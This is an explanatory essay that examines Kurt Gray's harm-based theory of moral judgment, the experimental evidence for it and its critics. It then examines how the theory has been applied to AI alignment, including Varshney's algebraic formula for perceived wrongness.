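# Kurt Gray's harm-based account of moral judgment and what it implies for AI alignment

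## What does Kurt Gray claim about moral judgment?

Kurt Gray is a social psychologist at Ohio State University, where he directs the Deepest Beliefs Lab. For more than a decade, he and his colleagues have argued that people condemn an act to the extent that they see it as someone harming a vulnerable victim. They argue that this holds for all moral judgments, including those about murder and flag burning.

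Gray's claim is about how people make moral judgments, and it leaves open how they should make them. In a podcast interview, Ohio State University's *Voices Kurt Gray* (2026), he said that philosophers and pastors study what morality should be, while psychologists study what ordinary people actually find wrong. The main rival to his account is moral foundations theory, in which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues argue that morality rests on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

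### Agents, patients and a template

Gray says in the interview that he was studying mind perception, which is how people judge how much of a mind something has, and wasn't looking for a single explanation of morality. People judge minds along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, intend and act, and experience is the capacity to feel, above all to suffer. People see a normal adult as having plenty of both, puppies and small children as having mostly experience, and God and Google as having mostly agency.

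People hold beings with agency responsible for what they do, and grant rights to beings with experience. Gray calls whoever people see as acting intentionally the agent, and whoever they see as able to suffer from the act the patient. On Gray's view, much of the argument over abortion is about whether a fetus has experience. People who think a fetus can feel pain think it can be a victim, while people who see it as a mass of cells do not.

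Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people reduce murder, cheating, theft, incest and disrespect to two elements, intention and pain. They compared this to the way Picasso, in a series of drawings, reduced an animal to a dozen lines. The result is a template, a rough mental sketch of an agent who means to hurt and a patient who gets hurt. Gray calls it "dyadic" because it has two parties.

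Gray and two colleagues tested the template with an invented verb. Nobody knows what gishing is, yet people who read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" at once take the man to have done something wrong. The experiments varied whether there was a victim ("John gished" or "John gished Mary"), whether John acted on purpose or by accident, and whether Mary cried or laughed. Participants, who answered under time pressure, condemned John more if there was a victim, if he acted on purpose, and if Mary cried. So the template's structure alone can produce a moral judgment, even when people don't know what the act is. The experiments don't test whether anything else can.

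### What separates the immoral from the merely bad

In 2018 Gray and Chelsea Schein stated the idea most fully, as the theory of dyadic morality. They argue that moral condemnation needs a norm violation, negative affect (feelings such as anger or disgust) and perceived harm, much as a fire needs heat, oxygen and fuel.

Gray and Schein argue that for an act to seem immoral, it must break a norm and provoke negative feeling, and people must also see a victim. Breaking a norm is not enough by itself, since giving a stranger a million dollars defies expectation and nobody objects. The philosopher Shaun Nichols had proposed that a moral rule is a norm backed by strong negative feeling. Gray and Schein reply with a case from Nichols's own work, in which a diner spits in his own soup before eating it. He breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners. But Gray and Schein say that because the act has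 no victim, it lacks the force of a moral offense, the sense that it would be wrong whatever any authority said about it.

They concede that people do call soup-spitting "wrong", but answer that the word is vague, since it is also "wrong" to spell "morality" with two m's and nobody deserves punishment for that. This is a fair point, but it means the case against Nichols depends on separating one sense of "wrong" from another. It also gives readers who feel that the diner has done something morally shameful little reason to change their minds.

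Gray's account depends on what "harm" means, and he and Schein use the word in an unusual way. Their sense is narrower than the ordinary one in that it requires an intentional agent, so a bad fall or an earthquake hurts people but is not harm. If arsenic turns up in a town's water thirty years after a mine has closed, the townspeople suffer whether or not anyone blames the company, but the suffering becomes a moral matter only for those who do. Gray and Schein also broaden the word considerably, because they define harm by what an observer intuitively perceives, which may differ from any measurable damage. They compare perceived harm to a fear of flying. A passenger can accept the safety statistics and still feel the danger, and that feeling explains the fear.

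Perceived harm also comes in degrees. Gray and Schein put murder and child abuse at one end, meditating alone outside on a summer's day at the other, and a large range of disputed acts in between. In their timed test, people took about 600 milliseconds to class murder and rape as harmful, about 700 for adultery and abuse, about 800 for prostitution and lying, and about 850 for disrespect and gossip. Judgments of immorality followed the same pattern, even after the researchers controlled for how unpleasant each act seemed in general.

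The theory's central prediction is therefore that the more harmful an act seems, the more immoral it should seem. In 2018 Gray and Schein called this a statistical relation that allows exceptions, though they expected any exceptions to be rare and unstable. In the interview, Gray makes the stronger claim that people who condemn an act always do so because they see it as harmful.

### How the template works

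According to this theory, people judge acts much as they classify animals. They recognize a bird by its resemblance to their picture of a typical one, without consulting a definition, so a robin seems a better example than an ostrich. In dyadic comparison, the moral version of this process, people compare an act with the template and condemn it more strongly the better it fits. A chief executive slapping a two-year-old fits very well because the agent, the victim and the blow are all obvious. A one-year-old squashing an ant hardly fits at all. People also blame an agent less when the causal link is less clear. For example, they blame a drug company less for a price rise if it sells the medicine to an intermediary that then raises the price.

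In dyadic completion, the reverse process, people to whom an act or outcome already seems wrong fill in whatever part of the template is missing. After a disaster with no culprit, they blame a corporation or God. When a wrong has no evident victim, they tend to find one, very often a child. Campaigners both for and against gay marriage, for example, have asked the public to think of the children. People also fill in causes. They hold a driver who was rushing home to hide cocaine more responsible for a crash than one on an innocent errand.

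Comparison and completion reinforce each other in what Schein and Gray (2016), in *Moralization and Harmification*, call the dyadic loop. They illustrate it with a sheltered person who sees her first pornographic magazine. If she has even an inkling that it hurts someone, it will seem slightly immoral. She then looks for more harm, which deepens the judgment, and she may end up convinced that pornography turns men into predators who molest their own daughters. Without that first inkling, pornography stays a matter of taste. Schein and Gray use the loop to explain moralization, the process by which people come to treat a preference or a practical question as a matter of right and wrong. They also use it to explain polarization, since two people whose views differ slightly at first can end up strongly disagreeing.

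Some acts instead come to seem less immoral, and Schein and Gray describe two ways this can happen. People may come to see a stronger harm on the other side, as when campaigners for gay marriage drew attention to the suffering of couples who could not marry. Or people may give up a whole worldview. Someone who no longer believes in an immortal soul no longer sees masturbation as damaging one. But the account doesn't seem to explain what keeps moral condemnation from growing. If any hint of harm makes an act seem more wrong, and seeming more wrong makes it seem more harmful, it is hard to see why gossip has remained a minor vice for centuries.

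Moral typecasting, which Gray described with Daniel Wegner in 2009, is the tendency to see each person in the template as either an agent or a patient, so that seeing someone more as one means seeing them less as the other. Heroes seem insensitive to pain. A victim who looks responsible for what happened seems to suffer less, which is how Gray and Schein explain some of the blame that falls on victims of sexual assault. A wrongdoer who has suffered a harsh punishment seems less to blame. Studies in the Deepest Beliefs Lab's *Papers* extend the idea to doctors, whom people see as godlike, and to military veterans, whom people see as capable but unfeeling.

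### Many moralities from one template

If everyone uses the same template, people must disagree because they fill it in differently. The agent may be a person, a corporation, a god or a secretive government agency. The patient may be a child, an animal, a future generation or a soul. The damage may be a broken bone, a humiliation or a spiritual defilement. Gray and Schein compare this to origami, where many shapes come from folding the same sheet.

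The anthropologist Richard Shweder found that Brahmans in India considered it highly immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. They believed that the son's vegetarian diet purified his father's "death pollution", and that eating chicken condemned his father's soul to suffering. They therefore saw an agent, a victim and a cause in a meal that an outsider would consider harmless. Gray and Pratt (2025) generalize from cases like this in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*. They argue that people everywhere build perceptions of harm out of intention, causation and suffering, and that culture shapes what those perceptions look like. In their account, people moralize values such as purity when they connect violations of them with harm.

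In the Ohio State University interview, Gray uses the example of Anita Bryant to argue that talk of harm can be sincere, rather than a respectable cover for disapproval. Bryant, a singer and the face of Florida orange juice, campaigned against gay rights in the 1970s. She predicted a chain of disasters that would spread from children to the family to the nation. Gray says the chain was not rational, but Bryant sacrificed her career over it, which people seldom do for a claim they don't believe.

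The immigration debate illustrates this scheme. Gray points out that each side has true stories of suffering. In one side's stories, the United States detains migrants at the border and children suffer, so officials are the agents, children are the patients, and detention is the damage. In the other's, people cross the border illegally and hurt American citizens, so migrants are the agents, citizens are the patients, and crime is the damage. Both sides condemn intentional harm to the vulnerable, but they cast different people as agents and patients. Typecasting should harden the division, because people who see migrants mainly as victims will struggle to see them as capable of wrongdoing, and people who see them mainly as a threat will struggle to see their pain. Gray doubts that statistics can help much. He says a story of suffering that fits a listener's politics makes contrary figures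 seem fake.

Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and nine colleagues, including Gray, tested whether people differ in whom they see as vulnerable. They posted a preprint in March 2024, and *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* published the finished article, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), online on March 12, 2026. It contains twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants in total, according to University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026). In most of the studies, people rated how vulnerable various targets are to harm and mistreatment, and the researchers checked how well those ratings predicted moral and political views.

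Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, describes several studies. In the first main study, 400 people judged six scenarios, such as students burning an American flag, and their vulnerability ratings predicted their condemnation better than their political orientation did. Another 932 people rated the environment, marginalized groups, the powerful (such as police officers) and the divine. Liberals saw the environment and marginalized groups as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. The same pattern appeared among 1,832 religious Americans. When 484 people considered eight hot-button issues, vulnerability ratings explained differences of opinion that moral foundations did not. Vulnerability ratings also predicted which real charities 186 participants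 chose to support.

The article's title slightly overstates the disagreement. Womick told Dolan that people at both political extremes rank the targets' vulnerability in much the same order, with transgender people and immigrants above police officers and CEOs. But the far left sees a much larger gap between the most and least vulnerable than the far right does. The University at Buffalo's statement that conservatives view all these groups as equally vulnerable goes further than Womick does.

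Most of these findings are correlations. If condemning an act makes its target look more damaged, as Gray's theory holds, then ratings of vulnerability could be a result of moral judgment as easily as a cause. In one experiment, 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. Participants who wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less harshly, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more harshly. This supports Gray's view that perceived vulnerability influences moral judgment, though the evidence comes from a single invented story and a rather leading writing task. The samples were also American and predominantly White, so nobody yet knows how widely the pattern holds.

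### From the 2012 statement to *Outraged*

The theory has changed since 2012, most of all in what counts as harm. The early version was about intention and pain. Gray and Schein later admitted that its claims went beyond the evidence, as many commentators had said at the time. Their 2018 version replaced pain with any damage that an observer perceives, including damage to a soul or a society. It also added norms and feelings alongside harm, and treated harm as a matter of degree. These changes allow the theory to cover far more of what people condemn, but they also make it harder to think of a condemned act that would count against it.

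Gray's later writings mostly apply the 2018 theory in new settings. In their review, Gray and Pratt apply it to anthropology and ask how one kind of mind could produce so many moral codes. In *Victimhood*, Gray and Kubin add the claims that morality evolved to protect people from victimization and that liberals and conservatives often identify different victims. *Outraged*, Gray's 2025 book for general readers, combines these evolutionary and political claims.

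Gray's book begins with human nature. Humans are apex predators today, but he argues that for most of their evolution they were hunted as well as hunting. In the interview he goes further and calls human nature "more prey than predator". As evidence, he points to human fingernails and to how a person would feel walking naked into a forest at dusk. Early humans survived by staying alert to threats and by living in groups, and a group protects its members only while they follow its rules. So, Gray argues, moral outrage is intense because people feel under attack when they see someone break the rules. Life has since become much safer, but people are still alert to threats, and Gray argues that they widen their idea of what is harmful as the graver dangers recede.

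Gray uses this account to explain political conflict. He argues that political opponents are trying to protect themselves, their families and their communities, but disagree about what the threats are and who needs protecting. He doesn't consider them evil or stupid. He therefore advises readers to give up trying to win, get to know the other person first, invite them to explain their perspective, and thank them for it.

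The evolutionary story makes it plausible that people are quick to see threats. It does not support a claim about "every moral judgment", since an animal that feared predators could also have evolved a separate revulsion at incest or disloyalty. For that stronger claim, Gray relies on asking people what they see, and in the interview he describes doing so from a bar. A philosopher had objected that his own mother thought it wrong, but harmless, to move the Barnes Collection to downtown Philadelphia, when its founder had insisted that the art stay at his suburban house. Gray suggested that they phone her. She said that the move was certainly harmful to the spirit of Mr. Barnes, to everyone who wants their wishes respected after death, and to a society that depends on promises. But she already thought the move was wrong when her son asked about harm, and dyadic completion predicts that people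 who think an act is wrong will find harm in it, so her answer cannot show whether she saw the harm before she judged the move wrong.

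## Does the evidence show that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm?

Gray's claim could mean three things. The weakest version is that harm matters more to people's moral judgments than anything else does. A stronger version is that perceived harm accompanies every moral judgment, so people see a victim whenever they condemn an act. The strongest is that perceived harm underlies every moral judgment, so people condemn an act because they see a victim and would stop if they no longer saw one. The story about the Barnes Collection supports only the idea that perceived harm accompanies moral judgment.

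Gray has usually made the boldest of the three claims. In 2012, he and his colleagues wrote that people fundamentally understand "all moral transgressions" as agency plus suffering. In a passage of *Outraged* quoted by Econlib, he writes that experiments consistently reveal that "our moral judgments are driven by perceptions of harm". Even his main critics accept the modest claim, at least for Western societies, so the dispute is about the other two.

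### Acts designed to hurt nobody

Moral foundations theory grew out of research on acts that seem to have no victim. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt and colleagues asked people about Mark and Julie, a brother and sister who have consensual sex with no apparent bad consequences. Most participants called this immoral and, when asked why, mentioned deformed children or ruined relationships. The experimenters rejected these answers because they had written the story to exclude such harms. Participants then could not explain their judgment, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. He concluded that quick feelings drive moral judgment and that people mention harm only afterwards.

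To explain those feelings, Haidt and his colleagues argue in the later theory that evolution has prepared people to moralize at least five kinds of concern, from care to purity. They describe this preparation as a "first draft" of the moral mind, which each culture develops in its own way. On this view, someone can condemn incest as degrading, or flag burning as disloyal, whether or not they also think it hurts anyone.

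Gray replies that the experimenters decided the story contained no harm, but the participants never agreed. In 2014 he, Schein and Adrian Ward tested whether people see victims in harmless wrongs before they have time to invent any. Under time pressure, participants tended to see victims even in acts such as masturbation and necrophilia. *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* (2016), by Schein, Ritter and Gray, reports that in another of those experiments, people saw suffering in children's faces milliseconds after a prompt about a harmless wrong.

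These results are evidence against the idea that harm is only a slow, deliberate excuse. They support the claim that perceived harm accompanies moral judgment, even in cases researchers chose as victimless. But Gray and his coauthors explained them by dyadic completion, in which people who already sense a wrong infer that someone suffered. If that explanation is right, the experiments show that moral judgment leads people to perceive harm, but leave open whether the reverse also happens.

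### Does disgust work through harm?

There are many disgusting acts that nobody considers immoral, such as cleaning up after a sick child. Schein and colleagues proposed that people condemn disgusting acts to the extent that the acts also seem harmful. They tested this with mediation analysis, a statistical method for checking whether the link between two measures weakens after accounting for a third.

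In their first study, 169 Americans gave their views on same-sex marriage. Condemnation correlated at 0.33 with disgust sensitivity and at 0.60 with the measure of perceived harm (1 would be a perfect correlation). Once the researchers accounted for perceived harm, disgust sensitivity no longer predicted condemnation. However, they measured perceived harm with a questionnaire about whether the world is a dangerous place, and did not ask whether same-sex marriage hurts anyone. The questionnaire is at best a very indirect measure of whether people see a victim in a particular act.

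The second study measured perceived harm more directly, by having 145 people each read one of ten religious statements, such as "God does not exist", and rate how harmful, threatening and dangerous it was. These ratings correlated with condemnation at 0.77, against 0.45 for disgust, and again accounted for most of disgust's effect on condemnation. But anger also accounted for most of that effect when the researchers used it in place of harm, so the analysis can't show that harm in particular turns disgust into condemnation.

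In the third study, 169 people rated 24 disgusting acts. Ratings of immorality correlated with perceived harm at 0.74, with weirdness at 0.45 and with disgust at 0.36. However, a third of the acts were plain offenses such as stealing from a neighbor, where everyone would expect harm to matter. Schein and colleagues acknowledge that such analyses don't give strict causal evidence, and fairly point out that some of the best-known claims for disgust also rest on correlations.

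In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (2022), Gray, MacCormack and colleagues randomly assigned healthy young adults to take either a placebo or propranolol, a beta-blocker that dampens bodily arousal. Neither participants nor experimenters knew who had taken which. Participants then rated how immoral, harmful and disgusting they found everyday offenses, such as lying, and strange ones, such as sex with a corpse.

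The drug did not directly change how harshly people judged. Perceived harm predicted condemnation in every kind of scenario, while disgust ratings predicted it mainly in the strange ones. The drug changed only how strongly disgust ratings predicted condemnation in those strange scenarios. This is evidence against the view that gut feelings drive all moral judgment. It is weaker evidence that perceived harm does, because the researchers randomly assigned the drug but only measured how harmful people thought the acts were.

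In the account behind the experiment, Gray and colleagues also concede something to Haidt. They expected people to judge how bad an everyday offense is from how harmful it seems, but to judge how harmful a strange act is from how disgusting it seems. The dispute is about the strange acts, and if judgments of them start with disgust, perceived harm may strengthen the condemnation but is hard to call its foundation. Gray and colleagues answer that such acts hardly ever occur outside psychology experiments, and that everyday offenses make up 99% of moral life. That is a good defense of the claim that harm matters most, but not of the claim that every moral judgment rests on perceived harm.

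### Haidt, Graham and Ditto's critique

The two camps clashed most sharply over politics. In 2015 Schein and Gray published seven experiments that compared the moral judgments of liberals and conservatives. In one, participants rated the immorality of short stories about harmful, unfair, disobedient, disloyal or impure acts. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray reported that the two groups differed significantly in only 12% of the analyses, and then only slightly. They added that in other research, ratings of harm and impurity correlated at 0.87, so high that the two were barely distinguishable. They concluded that liberals and conservatives share one harm-based template, and that moral foundations theory was wrong about their having different moral minds.

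Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto replied in their own post for SPSP, comparing dyadic morality to the Volkswagen diesels whose engines ran differently during emissions tests. They wrote that Gray and his colleagues claim in the introductions to their papers that all morality reduces to harm, but that their experiments test only whether harm is "central", meaning more important, more frequent or easier to bring to mind than other concerns, which still explain a good deal by themselves.

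Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) had already made a similar complaint, calling the boldest claims "almost assuredly wrong", though they meant it partly as praise for a theory worth arguing about. Gray has partly conceded the point. In 2018 Schein and Gray admitted that the evidence had not kept up with the early claims, but added that newer experiments had narrowed the gap. By 2022 Gray and colleagues were arguing that a harm template that predicted 99% of moral judgments would still be a good theory, just as people still say that birds fly despite the penguin. This is a reasonable defense of a generalization with exceptions, but Gray's claim in his 2026 interview allows none.

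The critics also said that Gray had misdescribed their theory. He describes each foundation as a separate mechanism that responds only to its own kind of offense, so evidence that people see harm in impurity would refute the theory. Haidt, Graham and Ditto say they never claimed this, and that the foundations are only predispositions to learn, which can overlap. Gray has largely kept his description, and in 2022 he and his colleagues supported it with Haidt's own phrase "switches in the brain", which does suggest that reading. Still, if the foundations can overlap, a correlation of 0.87 between harm and impurity is much weaker evidence against them. But it is then also harder to say what evidence would count against moral foundations theory, so both theories are open to the complaint that they can fit any result.

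The critics' objections to the method are more serious. Schein and Gray argued that liberals and conservatives hardly differ, using samples of 79 to 111 people. With fifty people in each group, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in ten. Schein and Gray also counted everyone who wasn't a self-described liberal as a conservative, including moderates and people with no particular politics, which would tend to shrink any difference. They said this was consistent with past work and cited Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, but according to the critics, they could not identify a supporting passage when asked.

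Some of the later work from Gray's side is stronger here. The 2016 disgust studies used samples at least about twice as large as their power analysis called for, and the first of them controlled for political orientation. The twelve studies of perceived vulnerability by Womick, Kubin and colleagues were far larger, and they begin to answer another of the critics' questions, why liberals and conservatives see harm in different places if their moral minds are the same. But these later studies don't fix the problems with the 2015 finding of near-identical judgments, which deserves little weight.

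Haidt, Graham and Ditto criticize Gray's account but accept parts of it. They agree that people readily imagine a victim or villain when one is missing, and they acknowledge that their own writings sometimes gave the impression that all moral foundations matter equally in everyday life. But they say that fairness repeatedly appeared in Schein and Gray's data as a separate concern that could not be reduced to harm.

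### Pain, injustice and impurity

In 2019, Jared Piazza and three colleagues argued that words such as "harmful" and "cruel", which Schein and Gray had used to measure harm, already suggest that someone has done wrong. A dentist causes pain, but few patients would call the dentist cruel. So Piazza's team measured harm by asking whether an act caused pain or reduced someone's well-being, and asked separately whether it was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest.

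First, 155 Americans described a real wrong they had recently seen or heard about. Injustice and harm both predicted how wrong they thought it was, injustice more strongly (0.48 against 0.29 in standardized terms). Impurity, disloyalty and disrespect for authority did not reliably add to the prediction. This largely fits Gray's account, since harm mattered and purity did not. Because people seldom mention incest or treason when recalling recent wrongs, the team then gave three further groups ten scenarios, two for each moral foundation. The table gives the estimated rise in the wrongness rating for each one-point rise in an appraisal, with the other appraisals held constant.

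| Appraisal | United States, 2016 (206 people) | United States, 2018 (251 people) | Greece (414 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Impurity | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Harm (pain or reduced well-being) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Disrespect for authority | no clear effect | no clear effect | 0.15 |

Harm contributed to judgments of wrongness in every group, but less than injustice or impurity did, and in Greece it also contributed less than disrespect for authority. Gray and Schein had objected, in the case of soup-spitting, that "wrong" is too vague a word, but the pattern hardly changed when Piazza's team asked the 2018 group how "morally wrong" each act was.

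Gray could reply that pain and well-being are too narrow as measures of harm. A believer may see a damaged soul or a weakened nation where nobody is in pain, and Gray's definition of harm includes both. Some of the injustice measure's success may also come from its wording, because "unjust" is nearly as close in meaning to "wrong" as "cruel" is. The impurity result is harder for Gray to explain. If disgusting acts seem wrong only because they seem to hurt someone, ratings of impurity should have added little once the researchers accounted for harm and injustice, but they added a lot. These results are correlations, as in most of Gray's own studies. They count against the claim that harm underlies every moral judgment, but they do not show what underlies those judgments instead.

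Joshua Rottman, a member of Piazza's team, and Liane Young, a coauthor of Gray's 2012 paper, found another difference in a 2019 paper. They showed that people judge violence and maltreatment much more harshly as the amount or frequency rises, but that judgments of sacrilege and deviant sex change relatively little. If people judged both kinds of act by how much harm they perceived, more of either should generally have seemed worse. Gray's general reply to findings like this is that purity scenarios tend to be weirder and less severe than harm scenarios, and that the differences disappear with more natural examples. That may explain why people condemn the two kinds of act to different degrees, but it is less obvious why weirdness would make them less sensitive to quantity.

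In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) agree with Gray that moral judgment is a kind of categorization, but argue that research on categories counts against his fixed template. What people notice about a thing depends on what they are doing. In one experiment, people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading about someone using one when a boat sank than after reading about a well-worn ball. McHugh and colleagues argue that moral categories shift in the same way, and that Gray is looking for an essence of morality that doesn't exist.

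Gray replies to such critics that the template is not a strict definition and tolerates exceptions. This answers only half of the objection, since McHugh and colleagues also doubt that categories have stable typical examples. They think people learn which acts are wrong one at a time, through repetition. A child who learns that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong may later group them under "causing harm", so the general idea of harm would result from moral learning instead of making it possible. They explain moral dumbfounding similarly, arguing that people learn that incest is wrong without ever discussing it and so have no practice at giving reasons. This explanation is plausible and doesn't assume that people perceive a hidden victim, but by itself it doesn't explain why they so readily name one.

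### What result would refute the theory?

If someone condemns an act but says that it hurt nobody, Gray can answer that they perceive harm without admitting it. If they say that it hurt a soul or a tradition, he counts that as harm too. In a review of *Outraged*, the psychologist Joachim Krueger concludes that Gray has turned his claim into an axiom that no evidence can disprove. Krueger writes that once people are outraged, the theory can always explain their outrage by the harm they must have seen, but it can't predict who will be outraged by what without a lot of outside knowledge of them and their culture.

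Krueger also says that harm explains moral praise poorly, since people admire those who visit the sick or honor the dead, and describing this as avoiding harm is a strain. This is a real gap, though mainly in a theory of all morality, and most of Gray's work is about condemnation. Krueger thinks too that Gray, despite insisting that he only describes morality, plainly wants people to be less outraged, which is a view about how they ought to behave. Krueger is less fair when he says that on Gray's theory any perceived harm must produce a moral judgment. The 2018 version also requires a broken norm and negative feeling, so Gray can allow that people see harm in boxing matches and prison sentences without judging it immoral.

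The charge of circularity is partly right. If the only sign that someone perceives harm is that they condemn the act, the theory predicts nothing. But researchers can ask people separately how harmful and how wrong an act seems, and the theory's central prediction would have failed if the two answers had been unrelated. Separate ratings can't settle which judgment comes first, however, because Gray also holds that seeing an act as wrong makes it look more harmful. The ratings also aren't fully separate if the question about harm uses a word that already implies wrongness, which was Piazza's point about "cruel".

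Experiments that manipulate harm provide stronger evidence, because the experimenter knows that the change in harm came before the judgment. Some of these, including several in *Promiscuous condemnation*, added intention and suffering to acts described with invented verbs such as "gishing". In one of Schein and Gray's 2015 experiments, people condemned an act more when told that it had made others suffer. These results show that perceived harm can cause condemnation, which Haidt and his colleagues never denied, since care is one of their moral foundations.

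Other researchers had found that people made to feel disgusted judged more harshly. Gray and colleagues replied that a tailwind makes a bicycle go faster without showing that bicycles run on wind. They argued that to find out whether bodily arousal drives moral judgment, researchers must reduce it and see whether condemnation falls, so they used propranolol to reduce it. The same standard should apply to harm. Adding a victim to a story shows that perceived harm can strengthen a moral judgment. To show that every moral judgment depends on perceived harm, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the condemnation disappears.

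The story of Mark and Julie was meant to describe an immoral act that harms no one. Gray's objection to it is sound, because readers can still perceive harm in a story written to exclude it. He and his colleagues say that a fair test must have participants rate both the harm and the immorality of the supposed exception, and also rate other acts that are clearly better and clearly worse. They wrote in 2022 that critics never do both, though Piazza's team had come close in 2019 by collecting ratings of pain, well-being and wrongness for ten acts of widely varying severity.

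A decisive experiment would combine these requirements. Researchers would persuade people that an act such as consensual incest harms nobody, confirm this with quick ratings that don't use words like "cruel", and then ask how immoral the act is. If people who saw almost no harm still condemned it strongly, the claim that harm underlies every moral judgment would be false. Gray could still say the ratings had missed a deeper intuition of harm, but Krueger's charge would be correct unless Gray could propose another way to measure that intuition.

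## Can an AI system represent human moral values as perceptions of harm?

AI alignment means making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. That requires some way to represent those values, and people's values conflict. Gray's account appeals to some alignment researchers because it offers one rule with a few inputs. A system could use the same template of agent, patient and damage for every community, and vary only what each community counts as an agent, a patient or damage. Perceived harm would only need to predict condemnation well, so this approach doesn't depend on the disputed claim that harm underlies every moral judgment.

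In 2019, Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester drew on dyadic morality to argue that an AI system's goals must reflect the variety of human moral intuitions. In *Scopes of Alignment* (2025), Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM Research criticize AI companies for giving their models a single set of values for every user and setting. They want developers to specify what a model must know or do, whether that applies generally or only in a certain context, and whether the model serves one person, a small group, a community or everyone. For example, a counseling system might emphasize individual therapy in the United States and involve the family in China.

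Varshney and colleagues prefer dyadic morality to moral foundations theory because they consider dyadic morality less universal and more sensitive to context. This contrast is doubtful, because Gray thinks the dyadic template is universal, and Haidt and his colleagues also expect cultures to develop their foundations differently. For an engineer, the advantage of Gray's theory is more that it has fewer things to measure. Varshney and colleagues also connect the theory with the "platinum rule" of treating others as they want to be treated. But Gray's theory is about how an observer sees the patient, and the observer may be wrong about what the patient wants.

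### Varshney's formula

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, turns the theory into something a computer can calculate. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads a description of an act and identifies the agent, the patient and the harm. It then rates the agent's intentionality (A), the patient's vulnerability (P) and how far the act causes harm (H), if necessary while playing a member of a particular community. An ordinary program combines the ratings into a score for perceived wrongness:

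W = k(A × P × H)^α

Because the formula multiplies the ratings, a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Smashing a rock doesn't wrong it, for example, because a rock has no vulnerability. The weight k is above 1 for acts that break a sacred taboo and below 1 for ordinary offenses. The exponent α describes a community's sensitivity. Varshney interprets an α below 1 as numbness and an α above 1 as vigilance, where even minor events cause great outrage.

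Suppose two people judge an official who detains a migrant at the border. Both rate intentionality at 0.5 and harm at 0.8, and k is 1. They differ only in how vulnerable they think the migrant is, the kind of difference Womick and colleagues found between liberals and conservatives.

| Perceived vulnerability | W if α = 0.5 | W if α = 1 | W if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
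| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.014 |

With α at 1, the first observer finds the detention three times as wrong as the second does, although they use the same rule. This illustrates Gray's explanation of moral disagreement. But raising α to 2, which should make both observers more vigilant, lowers both scores. Varshney doesn't fix a scale for the ratings, and on a scale from 0 to 10 a higher α would raise the scores instead. His interpretation would still fail, because on any scale a higher α increases the ratio between the scores for serious and minor offenses, here from 3:1 to 9:1. A community that is outraged by minor offenses would need a low α and a high k.

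The weight k causes a different problem. On Gray's theory, breaking a taboo seems wrong because people see it as harming someone, so P and H should already include whatever makes it outrageous. If taboos need extra weight, the formula in effect includes something like Haidt's purity foundation. The formula also leaves out two of the three ingredients in Gray and Schein's 2018 theory, a broken norm and negative feeling. A judge who sends a thief to prison would therefore get a high score even from people who approve of the sentence.

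### The added operators

Varshney adds several "operators", rules that adjust the ratings in ways Gray's research suggests. He writes typecasting as A ∝ 1/P, meaning that perceived intentionality falls as perceived vulnerability rises. But in the main formula, A describes the agent and P describes the patient. If the rule linked those two, A × P would be constant and the disagreement about the migrant would disappear. The second observer, who sees a third as much vulnerability, would have to see three times as much intentionality, which would be 1.5 on a scale that stops at 1. W would again be 0.36.

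So the rule must concern a single entity, which is how Gray describes typecasting. Varshney explains it the same way in words, although his diagram connects the agent's A to the patient's P. A working system would therefore need four ratings, for the agency and the vulnerability of each party. If the victim of an attack seemed to have provoked it, the system would rate the victim higher on agency and therefore lower on vulnerability, and would judge the attack less wrong. Strict inverse proportion still looks too strong, since people rate normal adults high on both agency and vulnerability.

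The completion operator supplies a missing agent or patient. For example, it can make the nation the victim of flag burning, which would otherwise score zero. But Varshney gives no rule for choosing the victim or deciding how vulnerable it is, so the score depends on the language model's guesses.

A third operator raises perceived intentionality when an outcome is bad. It rests on the Knobe effect, in which people hear about a chief executive who starts a profitable program without caring how it affects the environment. If the program harms the environment, they say the executive harmed it intentionally, but if the program helps, they deny that the executive helped intentionally. Varshney also writes this as a Bayesian update, in which suffering is evidence of intent. In his basic equations, though, suffering depends on the harm and the patient's vulnerability, not on intent, so it can't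 be evidence of intent once the observer knows about the harm. He gets the effect only by adding a separate link from suffering to intentionality. The observer then checks the result by asking, "Would I still be outraged if nobody had meant this?"

Attempted crimes are a harder case. Varshney says that people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing, but both can get a W of zero. This happens if a poisoner's intended victim never touches the cup, because H is then zero, while the accidental killing scores zero because A is zero. The obvious fix is for H to include threatened harm as well as actual harm. This fits Gray's definition of harm as something an observer perceives, but it changes what the language model has to rate.

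Varshney says he offers no evidence for the theory and leaves that to Gray, but Gray's experiments don't test the formula. The "gishing" results, for example, are as consistent with a sum of the three ratings as with a product. To choose between them, researchers would have to vary all three ratings across many acts and see which equation better predicts the judgments of people whose answers they didn't use to set k and α.

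### Protecting people instead of banning topics

Varshney's main practical proposal is that a safety policy should name the vulnerable people it protects and the suffering it should prevent. Developers often list what a model must not do, such as answer questions about explosives, write malware or impersonate real people. He considers such lists fragile because nobody can foresee every harm. Under his proposal, the system would assess who could suffer from each request, how badly, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit. For example, if someone wanted help working out when a former partner leaves for work each morning, the request would involve no banned topic, but the system should still consider how the former partner could be harmed.

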